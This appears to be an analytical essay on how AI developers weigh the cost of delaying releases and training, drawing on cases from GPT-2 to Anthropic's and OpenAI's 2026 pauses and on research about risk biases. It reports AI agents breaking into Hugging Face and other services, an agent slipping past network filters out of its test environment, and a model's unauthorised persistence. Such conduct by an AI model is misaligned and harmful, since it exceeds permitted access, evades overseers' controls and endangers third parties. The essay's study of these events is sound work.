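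Anthropic can still choose to wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused that release in November 2026. But rivals now have less basis for predicting when Anthropic will wait, which matters because all three companies' policies make some precautions depend on what others do.

### A cost without a number

None of the three policies gives a figure for the cost of delay or a method for estimating it. They don't state whether a company should measure a week's delay in revenue, in lives or in lead over a rival, or how it should add these together. Their numbers concern dangerous capabilities, the size of a severe harm or the timing of reports.

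Two executives could follow the same policy and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a four-week hold would avert $200 million of expected harm. An executive who thinks each week of delay costs the public $10 million would wait, since the total cost would be $40 million, while one who thinks it costs $100 million a week would go ahead, since the total would be $400 million. Both could explain in a Risk Report why they believed the benefits justified the risks, without having to publish their weekly estimates.

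The definition of severe harm can at least show how small a reduction in risk would justify a hold. For example, OpenAI's definition includes a harm of $200 billion. A hold that costs $200 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a harm by more than 0.1 percentage points.

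## How have AI companies argued for waiting or going ahead in actual cases?

The policies don't quantify the losses from a week's delay, so the best evidence of how companies weigh delay is the reasons they give for particular decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such explanations, the earliest for a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in convincing prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

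Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI look for misuse before each step, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any. Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

OpenAI did not estimate what other researchers lost by waiting. Some of them complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and making its results hard to check. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. So for roughly the last ten weeks of the hold, anyone could download something close to the model OpenAI was withholding. However, OpenAI reported that teams at Hugging Face and the Allen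 Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. This is some evidence that developers copy each other's restraint, at least when little money is at stake.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. In the system card, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI said it waited partly because it worried that the release would push competitors to hurry and lower their safety standards. It called this "acceleration risk".

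To study this risk, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters and asked how the release's timing, its publicity and the way the company sold the model would affect signs of a race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration.

OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months, and the system card does not explain why. It also doesn't state how much the forecasters expected the wait to slow the race, so a reader can't tell whether the difference would have been a week or a year. OpenAI called its method experimental. The forecast covered only the benefit of waiting, and OpenAI published no estimate of what six more months would have cost the company or its customers.

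Microsoft revealed on the day of GPT-4's official release that its Bing search engine had been running on an early version for five weeks, so the public had already been using the model. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for prohibited content. That figure compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much safer the six months of work made GPT-4.

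In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model it planned to publish for download. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that the launch had been due the following week and had already been postponed once. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that nobody can take back a model's weights (its learned parameters) once published, which is the basic argument for option value. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the company's High level. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, and OpenAI put no figure on the cost of the delay.

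### Claude Mythos Preview and the risk reports

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, an article from the University of Maryland, Anthropic had concluded that a broad release would be irresponsible because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. It instead gave access to selected technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had comparable models.

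In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public, which a company executive called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The selected companies therefore had a head start of about two months, shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues' simulation favoured. But because the public version was safer than the one these companies had been using, its release did not give attackers the full model's abilities.

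Anthropic's case for the restriction depended on its lead. The restriction mainly harmed hospitals, small firms and other organisations that had systems to protect but were not partners in the programme. There is no published estimate of this harm.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August, Anthropic pointed to its 186-page Risk Report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to weigh benefits against risks, but this argument can be made with hardly any estimate of the benefits. If the safeguards keep the risk close to zero, a delay would prevent almost no harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if it would sacrifice few benefits.

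The argument depends on the safeguards holding. Suppose they have a 95 per cent chance of doing so, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent if they hold and 10 per cent if they fail. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6 per cent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from cases where the safeguards fail. Judging whether a pause is worthwhile therefore requires a good estimate of how likely they are to fail, and the August report's verbal ratings are too vague to provide one.

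About a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His essay does not directly contradict the Risk Report, because he was worried mainly about more capable models that might arrive within 6 to 12 months. But it suggests that a judgement that no pause is necessary can quickly become outdated.

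### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Days after Anthropic argued that it did not need to slow down, OpenAI announced that it had already done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI paused mainly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026) and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

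The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company made the announcement, and OpenAI gave no date for starting it.

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Engineers had to rebuild the systems in which the company trains and tests its models, and research had to wait while they did so. OpenAI's phrase covers both, but only the wait is a cost of delay, because the rebuilding would have cost money even if research had continued.

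The only number OpenAI gave was for monitoring. It now uses automated systems to watch for dangerous behaviour in its most capable models, and estimates that they need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If all of a training run were monitored and the company had no spare chips, a ten-week run would take 12 weeks. That delay would be as long as the two-week pause, and it would recur in every later run of that length. The real delay is probably smaller, because only part of training needs this kind of monitoring.

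Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than wait for a fixed period. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out a similar principle in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that if the company could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of its models' capabilities, the standards should come first. Under that rule, the cost of delay does not affect the decision, so OpenAI would not need to estimate it.

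OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others.

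OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have lasted about six days, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to widen the pause on or just after 25 September. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops, but gave no estimate of the cost.

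During this pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay partly for persistence, so the same change made the model more useful and caused the safety problem. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model to release. It gave neither a new date nor a figure for lost sales.

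### Anthropic's six-week delay

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic argued, as it had in February, that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less. Five months later, Anthropic did hold back alone, but only for a few weeks.

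On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time for work on security and alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

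Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He reasoned that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap between the American companies and about an eighth to a quarter of their lead over China.

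This is the clearest description of a cost of delay in any of these cases, though it gives the cost in time rather than money. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, again without giving figures. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances have sometimes left it no choice.

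Amodei has been more specific about the harm a slowdown might prevent. In his September essay, he warned that a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might soon take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $200 billion and the company includes all of it in its calculation, a $1 billion delay that cut the chance of such an attack by more than half a percentage point would be worthwhile.

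Amodei had also explained why he thought a slowdown had become useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now learn much from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's delay provides little more than a tenth of a year.

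Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the company gave up much less than six weeks. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Both points are speculation. The length of a delay depends on when the company would otherwise have started, and outsiders can learn that only from Anthropic.

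### Ground given up and danger postponed

The day after Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project published a very different measure of the same delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that, by the group's median model estimate, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei was describing how much time Anthropic loses to its rivals. If they keep to their schedules and Anthropic cannot make up the time, its next model will arrive six weeks later relative to theirs. Lifland was describing how much later the danger will arrive. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its researchers are still working and can use its existing models.

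A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures Project's shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If Anthropic's researchers get the new model six weeks late, they lose only the extra speed it would have given them during that time. If it would have made their research 6 per cent faster, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If it would have made their research 50 per cent faster, they lose 21 days. The gap between the length of the delay and the progress lost should therefore narrow as AI does more of the research.

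So a six-week delay can set Anthropic back six weeks in competing for customers while postponing dangerous AI by only a few days. A rival that releases a better model in those six weeks may win contracts from Anthropic.

Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks to its rivals, because they have lost time too. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. If they delayed OpenAI's next model by the full 25 days, Anthropic would lose only 17 days relative to OpenAI. This comparison is rough, since the companies paused different kinds of training and OpenAI's largest run was on hold for longer.

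The distinction between the two measures also matters when estimating what the public loses. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a six-week delay to superintelligence would mean about 7 million deaths. But if the models that bring the danger also bring the medical benefits, and both arrive only two to three days later, the total falls to between 340,000 and 510,000. Both estimates assume that superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths as soon as it arrived.

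Anthropic's other new measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, would have a larger effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as experimental and reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei has also recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the effect of each wait, assuming developers maintain it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

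| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the six-week delay to pretraining, but it would postpone these milestones by more than four times as much as that delay postpones dangerous capabilities. The wait applies again to each new model, and it blocks the use of AI that speeds up progress most directly. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so the estimates in the first row show what the wait could achieve if the company made it permanent.

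Neither measure includes the benefit that Anthropic gave as its reason for waiting. Postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days achieves very little by itself, so the case for the delay depends on whether six weeks of work and the transfer of 100 people will make the next model harder to steal and better aligned. If they do, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

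Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks very small by making the right choices, and considers a pause in AI development neither possible nor desirable. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. He considers six weeks a step in the right direction but far too short, even if Anthropic loses half its lead over its closest rival.

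### What the companies counted

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Cost of waiting, as the company described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the full model | 9 months | No estimate |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Public release | 6 months of safety work | No estimate |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | Publication | About 3 weeks | No estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public release | No end date | No estimate |
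| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring needs about 20% extra computing power |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | No estimate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | No new date given | No estimate |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | "Very substantial" compared with a lead of a few months |

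None of the companies in these cases published an estimate of the cost of delay in money, lives or lost benefits to the public. Those that described the cost at all wrote about losing research time or falling behind. They may have made financial estimates in private, since their ordinary planning forecasts would provide most of the figures. But the published record contains almost nothing about how a company balances lost revenue against safety.

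What companies hold back has also changed. Until the summer of 2026, these decisions were about releasing models. The training holds that followed address dangers that exist before a model reaches any customer, such as theft or an agent escaping during a test. These holds have lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, much less than those on GPT-2 and GPT-4, though the length of the delay to OpenAI's largest run is unknown. Perhaps companies think a training hold does them more harm, because it also delays later models. Closer competition may also have made them less willing to wait.

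OpenAI and Anthropic set different kinds of end point for their delays. OpenAI's September pause was to last until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences, so nobody could calculate the total cost in advance. Anthropic named a month, which makes planning easier, but the safety work may not be finished by then. Anthropic did say "at least", so the delay could last longer.

All these accounts come from companies that chose what to publish. A company that considers ten delays and rejects eight may announce only the two it adopts, so the public will see only the cautious decisions. The GPT-4 system card is unusual because OpenAI published a forecast that favoured waiting but released the model anyway. Anthropic's argument in August is another exception, because companies seldom explain publicly why they decided against a pause.

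Companies' descriptions of the cost of delay may be slanted too. A company that wants credit for caution has a reason to call a short hold a great sacrifice. It may also hope to gain commercially. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei's concern may still be sincere, but this is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting his description of the cost.

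Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which Amodei considers essential for verifying any commitment to slow down. If those evaluators had access to planning documents, they could compare a training run's original start date with its actual one. They could also see which holds the company considered and rejected, and what it thought each would cost.

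## Which biases make delay look more costly than it is, and which do the opposite?

AI companies seldom publish a figure for the cost of delay, so a go/no-go decision may rest on a few executives' impression of that cost. Incentives and errors of judgement can both distort this impression. An executive who underestimates the risk of a rare disaster would want to correct the error, and better information can help. But better information doesn't remove the incentive for an executive who understands the danger and still releases the model because other people would bear most of the harm.

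### Learning about rare disasters from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then made one choice for real money.

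One of the six pairs resembles a decision about delay. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

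The main reason was that students stopped pressing too soon, typically after about 15 presses for each pair. As a result, 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the pair described above, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to the most recent outcomes, which seldom included the rare one.

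A company's history of releases is a small sample. If each release carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a company has a 55 per cent chance of making 30 releases without one. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine for a similar reason. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure, while few doctors have seen one. An engineer who has launched a dozen models safely and an analyst who has read a detailed description of an attack might similarly disagree about a delay, even if both accept the same probability.

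The effect is real but usually smaller than in the 2004 experiment. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and it almost disappeared on their main measure when both were risky. A hold with a known cost resembles a certain loss, so experience could distort that decision considerably. The distortion may be smaller if waiting is also a gamble because rivals might not wait too.

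Small samples explain most of the gap, though some of it remained when people's samples closely matched the true odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also found an effect beyond sampling error. But the choices in these experiments are artificial. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most experiments use a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options after seeing numbers. In the 2004 experiment, "rare" meant a probability of up to 20 per cent, and losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents.

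### Near misses that feel like successes

A company may come close to disaster and still become less worried. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups gave the manager with the near miss about the same rating as the successful one. Only the manager whose project failed got a clearly different rating.

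Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect the next decision. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described a version of the task in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), in which people had to decide whether to drive a rover on Mars or wait. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, with a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. When people knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, about three-quarters chose to drive. Without that information, only 13 per cent did. Both groups put the risk at 40 per cent, but the first group was more comfortable with it.

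Some reassurance after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an executive thinks that an AI agent's escape from a test has either a 10 or a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and considers both figures equally likely. Her average estimate is 25 per cent, and it should fall to 22 per cent after one harmless escape. But that escape may also show that escapes happen more often than she thought, which could raise the total risk.

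How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin report that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). People can also see the same event as evidence that the threat is serious, according to an article on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites conflicting studies of farmers, some in which near misses made farmers more careful and others in which near misses made them less careful.

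Managers can influence how an organisation interprets near misses. According to the trade magazine Design World, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. OpenAI seems to have taken its agents' attack on Hugging Face as a warning, since it gave the attack as a main reason for its two-week pause in August 2026.

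### Costs that come sooner or come with a number

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow may also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, although the extra wait is one day in both cases. Economists often model this by multiplying the value of all future outcomes by a fixed fraction.

Suppose a four-week hold in June would cost $200 million in sales and avert $250 million of expected harm over the following years. In January, both amounts are in the future, so an executive with present bias discounts them equally and plans to hold. By June, the lost sales are immediate. If she counts future harm at 70 per cent of its value, the hold seems to avert only $175 million of harm, which is less than the lost sales, so she releases the model.

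Most experiments on present bias concern people's own money, food or work, so they don't show how a company with a finance department would behave. Survey evidence suggests that managers sacrifice later gains to meet short-term targets. In John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal's survey of 401 financial executives, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research or maintenance to meet an earnings target. That may not be an error, though, because an executive whose pay depends on this quarter's share price could make the same choice after careful calculation.

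Delay can also look more costly than it is when lost sales are easier to quantify than the harm avoided. A finance team can put $200 million of lost sales in a spreadsheet, while the safety team may have only a range for the harm that waiting would avert, such as the $40 million to $400 million in the first section's example. If the cell for harm is left blank because nobody can agree on a figure, the harm counts as zero, which is below the bottom of the range.

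### Challenger and the burden of proof

The two Space Shuttle disasters are among the best-documented cases of managers weighing a schedule against a safety warning. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which had also had the worst leak of hot gas past the O-rings.

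During a conference call that evening, NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed their recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was not. Their data were too thin to do so. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

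This shift in the burden of proof greatly raises the probability of disaster needed to justify a delay. Suppose a day's wait costs $5 million and the loss of a shuttle and its crew is valued at $5 billion. If waiting for warmer weather would remove the danger, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds one in 1,000. A manager who will wait only if engineers show that disaster is more likely than not is using a threshold 500 times higher. NASA could evidently tolerate a short delay, since it had called off a launch earlier that day because of crosswinds.

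Missing information, as well as schedule pressure, contributed to the decision to launch Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it or that its engineers still objected. They also didn't know that a NASA manager had waived a launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, six times in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

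In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation for the waivers. She argued that each time a shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided it was within a safe margin and flew again. Damage that the original design did not allow became normal, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to the schedule. If she is right, nobody on the conference call needed to think that the schedule was worth a disaster, because years of safe landings had already made the danger seem small.

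### Columbia and the date on the screen saver

NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. The original design rules barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but debris damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA staff gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance job between flights. Vaughan had testified at one of the board's hearings about how organisations handle risky work.

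In October 2002, the shuttle Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the left bipod ramp, a part of its tank. A group that reviewed the launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from the ramp this way. This time, managers only asked the team in charge of the tank to find the cause. They set a deadline of 5 December, after the next planned launch, and later moved it to after Columbia's flight as well. In January 2003, foam from the same part of Columbia's tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven.

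A fixed date can make a short delay look far worse than it is, because even a week's slip becomes a missed target. NASA planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. A week's delay would have cut the station's use of the new section by only a week. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the Atlantis foam loss. A commentary on SpaceRef, a space news site, calls the goal arbitrary and says NASA distributed a screen saver that counted down to the date.

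At the time, NASA knew of four earlier flights that had lost foam from the ramp and landed safely. Those landings were weak evidence of safety, because even if each foam loss had a 53 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of four safe landings in a row.

### How clear were the warnings?

Anyone reading about the disasters today knows which warnings mattered, but Vaughan argued that the O-ring warnings looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them. The same could be said of the foam, since shuttles returned from missions with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles and another strike looked ordinary.

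The O-ring data show how hindsight can clarify a pattern. The conference call centred on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later looked at all the flights, including those without damage. The seals had shown heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. NASA had the records before the launch, but nobody on the call had presented them this way.

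Hindsight doesn't fully explain these cases, because Thiokol gave its advice in writing the night before the launch, and the photo group made its recommendation three months before Columbia's last flight. But investigators study disasters and seldom examine launches that went well after managers overruled a similar warning, or delays that turned out to be needless. The two losses therefore show how schedule pressure and familiarity can lead to a false approval, but not how often this happens.

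### Harm beyond what a company can pay

A company's own interests can also give it good reason to ignore part of the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that could not pay for all the damage they might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because both would take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage and spend too little on making it safe.

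Shavell's model compares the cost of care with the harm it prevents. Let x be the amount spent on care, and p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. Society does best when a firm minimises the total of its spending and the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

L is the size of the harm, as before. But a firm that must pay for any accident it causes, has assets of y, and is indifferent to risk as such will minimise:

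x + p(x) × y

If y is a quarter of L, the firm stops spending when another dollar of care would still prevent four dollars of harm.

In the example from the first section, a four-week hold costs $200 million and averts $200 million of expected harm by cutting the chance of a $20 billion loss from 2 to 1 per cent. Suppose the company is worth $5 billion and can't lose more than that. The same cut in risk then saves the company an expected $50 million, a quarter of what the hold costs. Even removing the whole 2 per cent risk would be worth only $100 million to the company.

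| Size of the harm | Expected harm averted | Part that falls on the company | Longest hold worth its cost to society | Longest hold worth its cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1.4 days | 1.4 days |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 1 week | 1 week |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $50 million | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $50 million | 40 weeks | 1 week |

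Harm beyond $5 billion makes no difference to the company, so the share of the harm that it counts, χ, falls from a quarter for a $20 billion harm to 2.5 per cent for a $200 billion harm. Limited assets therefore matter most for tail risks. If a safety team convinced the managers that a disaster would cause $200 billion of harm rather than $20 billion, the most profitable decision would stay the same.

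A company's incentive to wait also depends on the liability rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard the four-week hold as reasonable care, the company could escape all liability by holding, including for the 1 per cent risk that remains. The hold would then save it 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million, which is still less than the $200 million cost. But a company worth more than $10 billion would choose to wait. Under strict liability, even a company that could pay for the whole $20 billion harm would have no reason to prefer waiting, because the hold would save it only the $200 million it costs. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule reduces the problem of limited assets, because taking enough care removes the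 whole liability.

Insurance could restore the missing incentive, but a company with limited assets has little reason to buy it. If the $5 billion company insured itself against a $20 billion harm, three-quarters of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have paid. A government could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement may exclude some firms whose activities would be worthwhile, and that insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions.

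The largest developers can pay for much more than $5 billion of damage. Anthropic, with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit, could cover a $20 billion harm if a court ordered it to. The limit on what developers can pay would still matter for attacks that cause several hundred billion dollars in damage, like those Amodei has warned about, and it matters most for a disaster that left no court to award damages.

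### Biases that make waiting look better

Omission bias makes delay look less costly when releasing a system feels like an act and holding it back feels like doing nothing. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises the best-known evidence, a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. The child would be safer with the vaccine if its risk was anything below 10 in 10,000, but most people would accept only a risk well below 9 in 10,000. These people accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk at all.

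A person who would accept the vaccine only if its risk is at most half that of the flu treats harm from action as twice as bad as harm from inaction. An executive who felt the same about releasing an AI model would count the $200 million of expected harm in the example as $400 million, and would accept a hold of up to eight weeks, twice as long as the basic test allows.

Missing information can make people even more reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron's 1990 paper, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, also found that people were less willing to vaccinate if they knew that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine but couldn't test whether a child was in that group, even though the overall risk was the same. Similarly, an AI company might hold back a model because a decisive test exists in principle, even if nobody will be able to run it for years.

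Other researchers doubt that omission bias explains decisions about vaccines. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, gave questionnaires to 103 students and 192 other adults. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were equal. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to favour vaccination and others to oppose it.

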